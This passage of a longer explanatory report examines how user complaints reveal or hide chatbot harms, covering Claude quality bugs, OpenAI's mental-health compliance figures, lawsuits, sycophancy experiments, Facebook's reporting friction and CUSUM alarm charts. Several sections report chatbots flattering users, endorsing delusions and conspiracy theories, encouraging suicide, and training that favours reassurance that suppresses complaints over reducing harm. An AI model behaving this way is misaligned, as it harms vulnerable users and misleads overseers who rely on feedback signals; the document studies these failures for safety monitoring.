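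Anthropic had been investigating reports since early March, but at first it struggled to tell them from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. An invented example shows how easily a large local effect can disappear in a total. Suppose people start 100,000 sessions a day and complain about 1% of them, and the daily count usually lies between 850 and 1,150. A bug then triples the complaint rate in the 5% of sessions that people resume after a long break. The total rises from 1,000 to

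95,000 × 1% + 5,000 × 3% = 1,100,

which looks like an ordinary day. Among the resumed sessions alone, complaints rise from 50 to 150, which nobody would mistake for chance. But an analyst would have to think of separating those sessions first, and the complaints don't say "my session was idle for an hour". It helps if users supply details. Anthropic credits people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

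The most prominent public evidence was an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports its findings that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files and was making more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading at least part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of Claude's reasoning from view without reducing it. The analysis dates the start of the decline to late February, before any of the three changes, so either part of the reported decline wasn't real or it had a cause that Anthropic's account doesn't cover.

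Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently damaged Claude's answers. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's dates for two of them. One affected some requests to the model Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened in the last week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation, and that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong in the worst hour. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, that it had found the causes.

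In both 2025 and 2026, several partial faults overlapped, and users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models, and the 2026 faults were in the product built around them. Tests of a model on its own could miss either kind.

Anthropic's accounts describe worse code and confused answers, not injuries or broken safety rules, so they don't show that Claude had become dangerous. But staff and users weren't always running the same software, a weakness that safety tests could share. If a bug can make Claude forget why it is editing a file, a similar one might make a chatbot forget that a user has kidney disease. A single-question safety test would miss that too. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version the public uses.

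Programmers are also unusually good at noticing when a chatbot fails, because they know what they asked for and can often see within minutes that the code doesn't work. Their success is therefore weak evidence that patients would notice equally serious errors in medical advice.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide and psychosis

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to improve its answers to people in mental distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how often the answers followed the company's guides to good and bad behaviour. For each topic, an automated grader scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use, and clinicians compared the new version with the older GPT-4o. The fourth column below is calculated from the two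 before it.

| Topic | Old GPT-5, compliant | New GPT-5, compliant | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

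All the figures show improvement, but by different amounts. For psychosis, failures fell by 89% on the test but only 65% in real use. The clinicians' figures are lower still, but they can't be compared directly with the others because they use a different baseline, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 92% therefore means that the grader found 92% of answers compliant with OpenAI's guides, and some clinicians might still have rejected some of those answers.

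These scores also aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong so that the test would leave room for improvement. In ordinary use such conversations are rare but involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave that April, these shares come to 750,000 and 350,000 people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates.

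The old version's low score on psychosis also shows what the earlier tests had left out. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but the company didn't say it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies until October 2025. Newspapers and magazines had been reporting on delusions linked to ChatGPT since May, about five months earlier. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in GPT-4o's safety documentation in August 2024. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company had also begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer.

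Long conversations were another weak point. OpenAI said that the October version's safety held up better over long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which implies that the earlier safeguards weakened more as a conversation went on. It built a new test from difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable. Longer conversations add risk even if the safeguards don't weaken. If 1% of answers fail and the failures are independent, someone who receives 20 answers has an 18% chance of at least one failure, and someone who receives 200 has an 87% chance. OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", which carry warning signs forward so that the model can detect a risk that builds over several conversations.

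### Lawsuits and complaints to the FTC

None of OpenAI's October figures measures whether fewer people came to harm. The main public evidence on that comes from complaints and lawsuits. Gizmodo used a records request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission had received in a year. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. In others, people reported that a dog fell ill after ChatGPT gave feeding advice, and that its instructions for cleaning a washing machine led to burned skin. The complaints that most struck the reporters were about mental health.

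The 93 complaints show that people had described several kinds of harm to a public body. But so much harm goes unreported that the number of complaints doesn't indicate how common these problems were.

Lawsuits contain much more detail. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a legal group that represents people suing OpenAI, Allan Brooks says he had used ChatGPT without trouble for almost two years. The complaint alleges that in May 2025 ChatGPT changed without warning and led him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI had already rolled back the sycophantic update, so if the allegation is right, the rollback didn't remove the danger.

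The number of cases has grown quickly. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight American states also sued the company on a single day in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse it of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC has subpoenaed the two companies over safety incidents.

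OpenAI's scores and the number of lawsuits have both risen, but this doesn't show that the scores have stopped tracking harm. People may sue a year or more after the events they describe, so a case filed in 2026 may concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Publicity and specialised law firms can also make people more likely to sue. A fair comparison would group cases by whether the alleged harm happened before or after 3 October 2025, then divide the number of cases in each group by the number of relevant conversations in that period. OpenAI has much of the information needed for this, but the public does not.

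The lawsuits are allegations, and even if a court accepted one, that would establish only what happened to one person. They still deserve attention from anyone who designs safety tests, because a test could imitate some of the situations alleged in them, such as a model behaving well for two years and then encouraging a delusion over many conversations.

### What users' posts show in bulk

Researchers can also look for patterns across thousands of posts instead of waiting for one to go viral. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped the posts into topics without a preset list, and a language model then labelled each post. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November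 2025. The share about feeling attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update.

The researchers then asked how early an automatic monitor could have sent an alert. Their monitor compares a topic's share of new posts with its past share, and sends an alert when the share has grown by more than 5% and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. On the historical data, it would have sent an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophancy episode.

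That is an impressive lead, but the researchers knew from hindsight that therapy was the topic to watch. An analyst in 2024 might have picked another topic, and a monitor that relied on topics learned in ChatGPT's first 16 weeks never sent an alert about therapy. More importantly, the alert would have shown a change in use, not in harm. Many users were grateful. In about 20% of the posts on therapy alone, they told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

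A developer could still have used the alert, because growing emotional use increases exposure to any fault in the chatbot's emotional advice. An alert in October 2024 would have been a good reason to test how GPT-4o treated lonely or delusional people, before any tragedy prompted the company to do so.

Counts of complaints would have been a poorer guide to safety. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. In the week after the release, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from the usual 125, and 27% of them complained about the change, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved therapy, companionship or a similar attachment, although OpenAI's researchers put such uses at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. These users were angry about losing a model that others blamed for delusions. The surge was evidence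 that some users depended strongly on GPT-4o, but it couldn't be used to tell which model was safer.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, compared Reddit posts about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They collected popular discussions from 51 forums and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model sorted the problems into seven categories of risk defined by the US standards agency NIST. The most common category was reliability, meaning that the chatbot got things wrong or didn't do its job. These problems have little to do with tests of dangerous requests. Among the other categories, users linked ChatGPT more with safety and fairness, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security.

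These differences are not a fair way to rank the products, because people use the chatbots for different purposes and the researchers collected top-ranking posts, which favours problems that many readers find interesting. Small differences may also be sorting errors, since the sorting matched human labels on 87% of 200 examples. Because reliability is the largest category of complaint, a developer that investigates only that category will spend its time on wrong answers and may never reach the few complaints that describe serious harm.

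### How often are complaints of decline wrong?

Chatbot users often say that a model has got worse. In the Reddit forum, 3.0% of posts, or roughly 4,100 over three years, alleged a recent decline in quality. Dai, Garcia and colleagues didn't check whether the allegations were true, and apparently no one has published a count of how often such complaints prove unfounded.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases can't show how often complaints point to a real fault, because companies are more likely to publish a case when they find one. If a company investigates 30 waves of complaints in a year and finds a fault behind three, the public may read three detailed postmortems and hear nothing about the other 27. Complaints would then look far more reliable than they are.

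Users can perceive a decline that didn't happen, for several reasons. They may give the chatbot harder tasks as they grow used to it, or remember its early successes better than its early mistakes. On r/ChatGPT, the share of requests for help that said the product wasn't working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. The researchers think users had developed firmer expectations. Among posts about companionship, 6.6% alleged a recent decline, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy. The same update may therefore seem much worse to someone who regards the chatbot as a friend.

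Users can also correctly notice a decline but misidentify its cause. In both 2025 and 2026, some users suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed the bugs alone. In March 2026, however, Anthropic deliberately lowered reasoning effort, which reduced the computing used per task. The company says it did this to shorten delays. Outsiders have to take its word for that because the company investigated itself.

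A developer could measure fairly easily how reliable these complaints are. It would need to keep old versions of the whole product, including the instructions and surrounding software, and set a rule in advance for which waves of complaints to investigate. For each wave that met the rule, it would run the old and new versions on the same tasks, have reviewers compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and publish the result even if the reviewers found no difference. After a few years, the developer would know what share of complaint waves had led to a real fault, and so how seriously to take the next one.

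## Which harms do complaints miss, and how can complaint data be distorted?

Even a developer that investigated every wave of complaints would miss harm to users who see no reason to complain. Many of these users are content because the system works well, but some have been harmed and like it anyway. The clearest evidence of this comes from chatbots that give personal advice.

### Satisfied users who come to harm

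Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

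The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either flattering or critical. The table compares participants who got flattery with those who got criticism.

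| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that wrote them more, and were more willing to return with similar questions. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

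Warning users would probably not help much. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users already know models flatter them. In the second experiment, people gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI but were swayed by them just as much.

The experiments measured beliefs and intentions straight after one exchange, so they don't show whether any relationship suffered. They also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less so. Either way, a developer relying on ratings would have preferred the version that left people less willing to make amends.

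Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without reading them directly. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

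The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on whether users had noticed it. The share of thumbs up was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The classification method partly explains these low ratings, because the software often identified this kind of harm by the user's regret.

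Sharma and colleagues can't say how users would have rated a better answer, and their classifier makes mistakes. But if harmed users are at least as pleased as others, an analyst who reads only the conversations that users disliked will be looking in the wrong place. Suppose 1% of rated conversations are harmful, and users approve of 85% of the harmful ones and 80% of the rest. The harmful share is then

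0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.792) = 1.06% of approved conversations, and

0.0015 ÷ (0.0015 + 0.198) = 0.75% of disapproved ones.

An absence of complaints doesn't show an absence of harm. Users don't report harms they don't recognise, so the developer should expect no reports of such a harm whether it affects ten people or ten thousand.

The best available check is to survey a random sample of users, including those who have never complained, about what they have done rather than whether they are satisfied. The survey might ask whether they have stopped taking a medicine or ended a relationship after talking to the chatbot. Asking again some months later would catch regrets that take time to form. The answers still need interpreting, since leaving a partner may have been a good decision. The people who fared worst may also be the hardest to reach.

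Rare harms also need large surveys. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a random survey of 3,000 would include about three affected users. The developer could reach more of them by inviting more users who ask about relationships or health, where Sharma and colleagues found most of the risk, and giving each of their answers less weight to compensate. But that requires analysing people's most private conversations to decide whom to contact, and some users would reasonably object.

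### People who cannot complain

Other people would object if they knew what had happened, including the patients whom the cost-predicting software ranked too low for extra care. A hospital contacts the patients it selects for such a programme, so the others may never learn that the programme exists or that a score excluded them. Telling all patients their scores would help only those who could judge that theirs were too low. Comparing scores with medical records, as Obermeyer's team did, can detect these errors without complaints, but it requires access to the records and a good measure of illness.

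Some of the people affected never used the system. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and users ended relationships because of it. In the flattery experiments, too, the chatbot never heard from the person who doesn't get an apology. A reporting form open to non-users would help the women whose photos Grok edited to undress them, because they can see the images, but not a partner who doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. For that harm, it is more promising to have reviewers or software check random conversations for judgments about absent people, though a transcript can't show whether a judgment was fair.

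Children under 13 may not report harm on Instagram or Facebook because Meta bans them from both. A ten-year-old who reports a frightening message could lose the account. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) cites evidence that roughly 10% to 12% of children under 13 in the EU use one or both services. An adult reporting an underage user needs up to seven clicks to reach the form, and often nothing happens afterwards. These April findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

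School surveys and clinic records can include children who won't complain to the company. The New Mexico court relied on such evidence. A school survey shows how children are doing, but it can rarely link their distress to one app or feature.

Language can also keep people from reporting harm. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a research note, leaked in 2021, which found that Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan into Pashto, one of the country's main languages. A low number of complaints from Pashto speakers would therefore be weak evidence that they saw little hate speech. Translating the form is easy, but the reports are of little use unless the company also employs people who can read the posts.

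Finally, a harm may be too small for any one person to notice. In the live-chat experiment, flattery lowered willingness to make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Each participant talked to only one version of the chatbot, so nobody could have felt the difference. Cheng and colleagues could measure it only by comparing groups of hundreds of people. Across millions of conversations, an effect of that size could prevent many apologies without prompting any complaints.

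A developer can look for such effects by giving a random group of users a different version and comparing the groups later, as Instagram did with its holdout group. The comparison has to run for as long as the harm takes to develop. If users lose friends over several years, few companies will keep an old version running long enough to detect the harm.

### Extra steps and filtered reports

Complaints also become less reliable once handling them costs the operator money. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* describes an internal Facebook note from August 2019 about the cost of moderating hate speech. About three-quarters of the money was spent reacting to problems such as user reports, and a quarter on finding hate speech before anyone reported it. The note's options for saving money included ignoring complaints that seemed "benign" and "adding friction to the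 appeals process". A spokesperson denied that the note called for budget cuts or that Facebook had made any, and said the hours its teams spent on hate speech had increased every year.

The *Wall Street Journal* examined the leaked documents and found that some such changes went ahead. According to a passage that Slashdot quotes, Facebook added steps to its reporting process that sharply reduced the number of complaints. Facebook told the newspaper that it put the savings into better algorithms. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that the company also cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints, and that the changes together "inflated the apparent success" of its AI in public statistics.

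Suppose, for example, that software finds and removes 800 hateful posts a day, and reviewers remove another 200 after users complain. The software accounts for 80% of removals. If extra steps in the complaint process halve both the complaints and the removals they lead to, the software accounts for 800 of 900 removals, or 89%. It looks better, although it finds no more than before and 100 more hateful posts stay up each day. Facebook's own staff had a much lower opinion of the technology. A senior engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech, and another team estimated 3% to 5% in 2021.

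In response to the newspaper's reporting, Meta said that removals were the wrong thing to focus on and that prevalence had fallen to 0.05% of views. Prevalence does have an advantage here, because making complaints harder to file doesn't directly lower it. Prevalence and complaints miss different things, so an analyst with both is less easily misled than an analyst with only one.

An operator can also accept complaints without reading them. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Facebook told some users it couldn't review their reports because of high volume, after automated tools had judged those reports to be lower risk. Facebook began sending these warnings in March 2020, when it was short of moderators, and was still sending them three years later. A service with billions of users can't avoid some filtering, but software that fails to recognise a kind of abuse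 in posts may also fail to recognise it in reports, and then nobody reads the reports that could expose the failure. Having people review a random sample of the reports that the software closed would reveal such failures at a modest cost.

In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's reporting forms contained unnecessary steps and deceptive design that could be "confusing and dissuading", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta denied breaking the law. Commitments that became binding in November 2026 require it to cut the number of clicks and drop "emotionally manipulative" wording. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that this wording included messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting.

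Small obstacles to reporting can greatly reduce the number of reports. If one person in ten gives up at each click, 81% of those who start a report will finish a two-click process, 31% an 11-click process, and 12% a 20-click process. On that assumption, cutting the process from 11 clicks to two would produce 2.6 times as many reports for the same amount of illegal content, and cutting it from 20 to two would produce 6.7 times as many.

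An operator that changes its reporting form can measure the effect by still showing the old form to a random 5% of users for a few weeks. If the new form brings in 60 reports per million users and the old one 30, the analyst can double the earlier counts to make them comparable. This corrects only for people who found the form, because those who never looked for it or gave up on reporting years ago appear in neither count.

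Collection by an outside body is a stronger safeguard, because the operator doesn't control the reporting form. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, December 2026) said that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU, and that Meta lacked adequate tools for reporting them. It suggested that Meta and banks exchange warnings about suspicious content. The aim is to stop scams, but banks' fraud records could also be used to check Meta's complaint counts, since victims who never report an advertisement may still ask their bank for a refund. The bank may not know which advertisement, or even which website, led to the loss, though.

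### Organised false reports

Outsiders can also distort complaint data by inflating it. Suppose a platform normally receives 40 reports a day about harassment, and 500 members of a political group agree to report one opponent's harmless posts. The count rises to 540. If the platform's software hides posts that attract many reports, the campaign silences someone who did nothing wrong. Reviewers may also miss the 40 genuine reports because they can't clear the queue.

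Coordinated reports would also distort the results of the duplicate-report method that Liu and colleagues used for New York's trees, which depends on people reporting independently. An analyst who applied it to the 500 reports would conclude that users report harassment very quickly, and therefore that little goes unreported.

A platform can remove most of the inflation by counting reported posts instead of reports, so that 500 reports about three posts count as three. It can also give less weight to accounts whose earlier reports were unfounded. Both methods have drawbacks. If one viral post harmed thousands of people, counting it once hides the scale of the damage, and a first-time victim has no record of accurate reports. Genuine complaints can also arrive in a rush and sound alike, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and the r/ChatGPT forum filled with objections. To tell whether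 a sudden rise is real, the platform has to read a random sample of the reports and check them against the content they describe.

### Training a model to avoid complaints

The most serious distortion can be unintentional. Developers train models on user feedback, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to attract fewer complaints can succeed by causing less harm or by making harmed people less likely to complain. The table compares invented monthly figures for two ways of changing the chatbot's answers to kidney patients.

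| Version | Patients harmed | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Recommends ibuprofen half as often | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Gives the same advice with more reassurance | 200 | 1% | 2 |

Training that rewards a low complaint rate favours the reassuring version, which cuts complaints by 80% without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Complaints tracked harm only while the share of harmed patients who complained stayed at 5%, and training changes that share.

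How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, and optimising for their participants' ratings would certainly push in that direction. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score answers during training in place of human raters. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked without the preference model.

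Users apparently preferred such answers. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, didn't favor these answers, but it didn't correct for the users' preference either. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the prompts were artificial and picking the best of 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than a full course of training.

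The usual remedy is to keep some signals out of training. A developer might train on thumbs ratings but reserve written complaints and follow-up surveys for checking the result. This works only if the reserved signals differ enough from the training signals. If training on thumbs ratings makes a chatbot more reassuring, it will probably do better in a satisfaction survey too, even if the developer never trained on one. A blood test is a much better check because reassurance can't improve a patient's kidney function, but the results arrive late and someone has to link them to the conversation.

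A reserved signal also becomes a poorer check each time developers use it to choose between versions. If a developer builds ten versions and releases the one with the fewest complaints, it has optimised for few complaints even though none of the ten trained on them. Developers can slow this decline by consulting the signal rarely, for instance only to veto a release already chosen on other grounds. They should still read complaints and repair the faults they describe. But they need a fresh random audit of answers to kidney patients to find out whether a repair worked, since complaints could fall only because the new answers sound better.

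## How can an alarm tell a failing metric from noise?

Complaint counts rise and fall by chance. A developer that receives 400 complaints about health advice in an average week might receive 430 the next, with no change to the chatbot. Staff who investigated every such rise would soon stop taking them seriously, but if they waited for an unmistakable jump, they could miss a smaller, lasting rise for months.

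A *control chart*, which factories have used to monitor faulty parts, tracks a measurement over time and signals when it has drifted further than chance would easily explain. If the chart tracks reports of harm, an alarm shows only that the number of reports has changed. The developer still has to find out whether more people are being harmed or more are reporting it, and whether the compliance metric failed to reflect the change.

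### The cumulative sum chart

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. Each week the analyst takes the number of complaints, subtracts a fixed *reference value*, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. In symbols,

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + X(t) − k),

where X(t) is the number of complaints in week t and k is the reference value. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, h. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the reset prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later deterioration.

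The reference value lies between the normal rate and the rate the developer wants to detect. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice as

k = (raised rate − normal rate) ÷ ln(raised rate ÷ normal rate).

To detect a rise from 400 to 500 complaints a week, k is 100 ÷ ln(1.25), or about 448. In normal weeks the sum falls by about 48 on average, so it stays near zero. If the true rate rises to 500, the sum grows by an average of about 52 a week, and if it rises to 600, by about 152.

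This invented example covers seven weeks and uses a threshold of 252. The developer releases a new version at the start of week 4.

| Week | Complaints | Complaints minus 448 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | −38 | 0 |
| 2 | 455 | +7 | 7 |
| 3 | 390 | −58 | 0 |
| 4 | 520 | +72 | 72 |
| 5 | 480 | +32 | 104 |
| 6 | 550 | +102 | 206 |
| 7 | 505 | +57 | 263 (alarm) |

If weekly counts normally have a standard deviation of 60, three standard deviations above average is 580. No week in the table reaches that, so a rule that looked at each week separately could easily have missed the change.

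### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, where h is the threshold in units of log-likelihood. With weekly counts, setting h to ln(520) = 6.25 guarantees an average of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, between false alarms. Dividing h by ln(raised rate ÷ normal rate) converts it into complaints. For a raised rate 25% above normal, the threshold is 6.25 ÷ 0.223 = 28 complaints.

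A threshold of 28 would be far too low for most real complaint data. If weekly complaints average 400 and follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is 20. Complaints usually vary more than this distribution predicts, because a single outage or news story prompts many people to write at once. If the standard deviation is 60, the variance is nine times as large, and the threshold has to be about nine times as high, which gives the 252 in the example.

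Severe reports are much rarer, so a rise in them takes longer to detect. For a rise from 2 to 3 severe reports a week, the reference value is 1 ÷ ln(1.5), or about 2.47, so the sum grows by only 0.53 a week. Each delay in this table is the threshold divided by the weekly growth.

| Average time between false alarms, at least | All complaints: threshold | Delay if they rise to 500 | Severe reports: threshold | Delay if they rise to 3 |
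|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 159 | 3 weeks | 9.7 | 18 weeks |
| 10 years | 252 | 5 weeks | 15.4 | 29 weeks |
| 100 years | 345 | 7 weeks | 21.1 | 40 weeks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about two weeks to the detection delay for all complaints and 11 weeks for severe reports. The guarantee also sets the threshold higher than necessary. By a closer approximation, a threshold of about 10 severe reports is enough for roughly ten years between false alarms, and it cuts the delay to about 17 weeks. Free software, such as the function documented in Quantargo's *arlCusum* (2021), can calculate the average time between false alarms more exactly.

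Even 17 weeks is too long to wait if people are dying. In *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, Rogerson and Yamada note that for some biological agents a single case is enough for an alert, without a sophisticated statistical system. A developer should likewise investigate every credible report of a death, and use a chart for problems that matter mainly when they become more common.

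A chart that averages ten years between false alarms still has about a 10% chance of one in any given year. A developer that ran 200 such charts, one for each type of complaint, would get about 20 false alarms a year. Health regulators face this problem on a larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) discusses how to monitor more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths at once.

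These calculations also assume that the developer knows the normal rate. Soon after a launch, the developer may have only a few months of data, and if it underestimates the rate, the chart will raise too many alarms. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts for average counts between 0.1 and 10 per period. When they estimated the average from past data without allowing for error, 40% to 60% of the charts raised false alarms more often than intended. An earlier recommendation was to collect at least 200 periods of data first, which is nearly four years of weekly counts.

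Heidema and colleagues instead raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. They tested their method on past reports of chikungunya, a viral disease, among returning travellers. When the method included some prior knowledge of likely infection rates, it detected nine major outbreaks and raised one false alarm.

Researchers have also begun to apply CUSUM charts to medical AI. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested one on software that looks for breast cancer. The chart detected a performance shift of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms. They also show that a chart can work without confirmed diagnoses, for example by tracking how often the software gives a negative result. Such a chart gives an early warning, but that rate could also change because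 the mix of patients has changed.

### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the CUSUM to records from two British medical scandals to see whether it would have caught the harm sooner. One set of records covered heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The other covered patients aged 65 and over who were treated by Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people.

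A fair test has to allow for how ill the patients were. *Debate* gives the scores that a risk-adjusted CUSUM uses. If a patient's expected risk of death is p and the analyst wants to detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor R, the score is

ln[R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies, and

ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

With R = 2, a patient's death adds 0.60 to the sum if their risk of dying was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A surgeon who takes on dangerous cases therefore doesn't trigger an alarm merely because more of their patients die.

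In Bristol, an alarm could have sounded after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out, but the operations in the data continued until 1995. For Shipman, it would have sounded in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and whose patients analysts compared with his. Police arrested him in 1998. The same test found nothing unusual about a team of heart surgeons in London.

An alarm in 1985 would have come after Shipman had already killed about 64 people, since Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th victim. They also stress that the alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of family doctors' patients.

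A study for the public inquiry then charted patient deaths for 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve charts crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman's. The other 11 doctors had many patients in care homes, which probably explained the deaths. At that rate, charts for the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 320 alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

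Tests of this kind can agree fairly well with official assessments when the records are good. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran a risk-adjusted sequential test on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test flagged excess deaths six times, at three hospitals, while the state's annual reports had flagged them five times, at two hospitals.

### Finding a group that suffers more harm

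A chart of all complaints can miss a fault that affects only a few users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues designed a sequential test to find the groups affected by such faults. For each group, the test checks whether its share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where β is a chosen factor. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, the test checks for evidence that the group files more than 15% of the reports.

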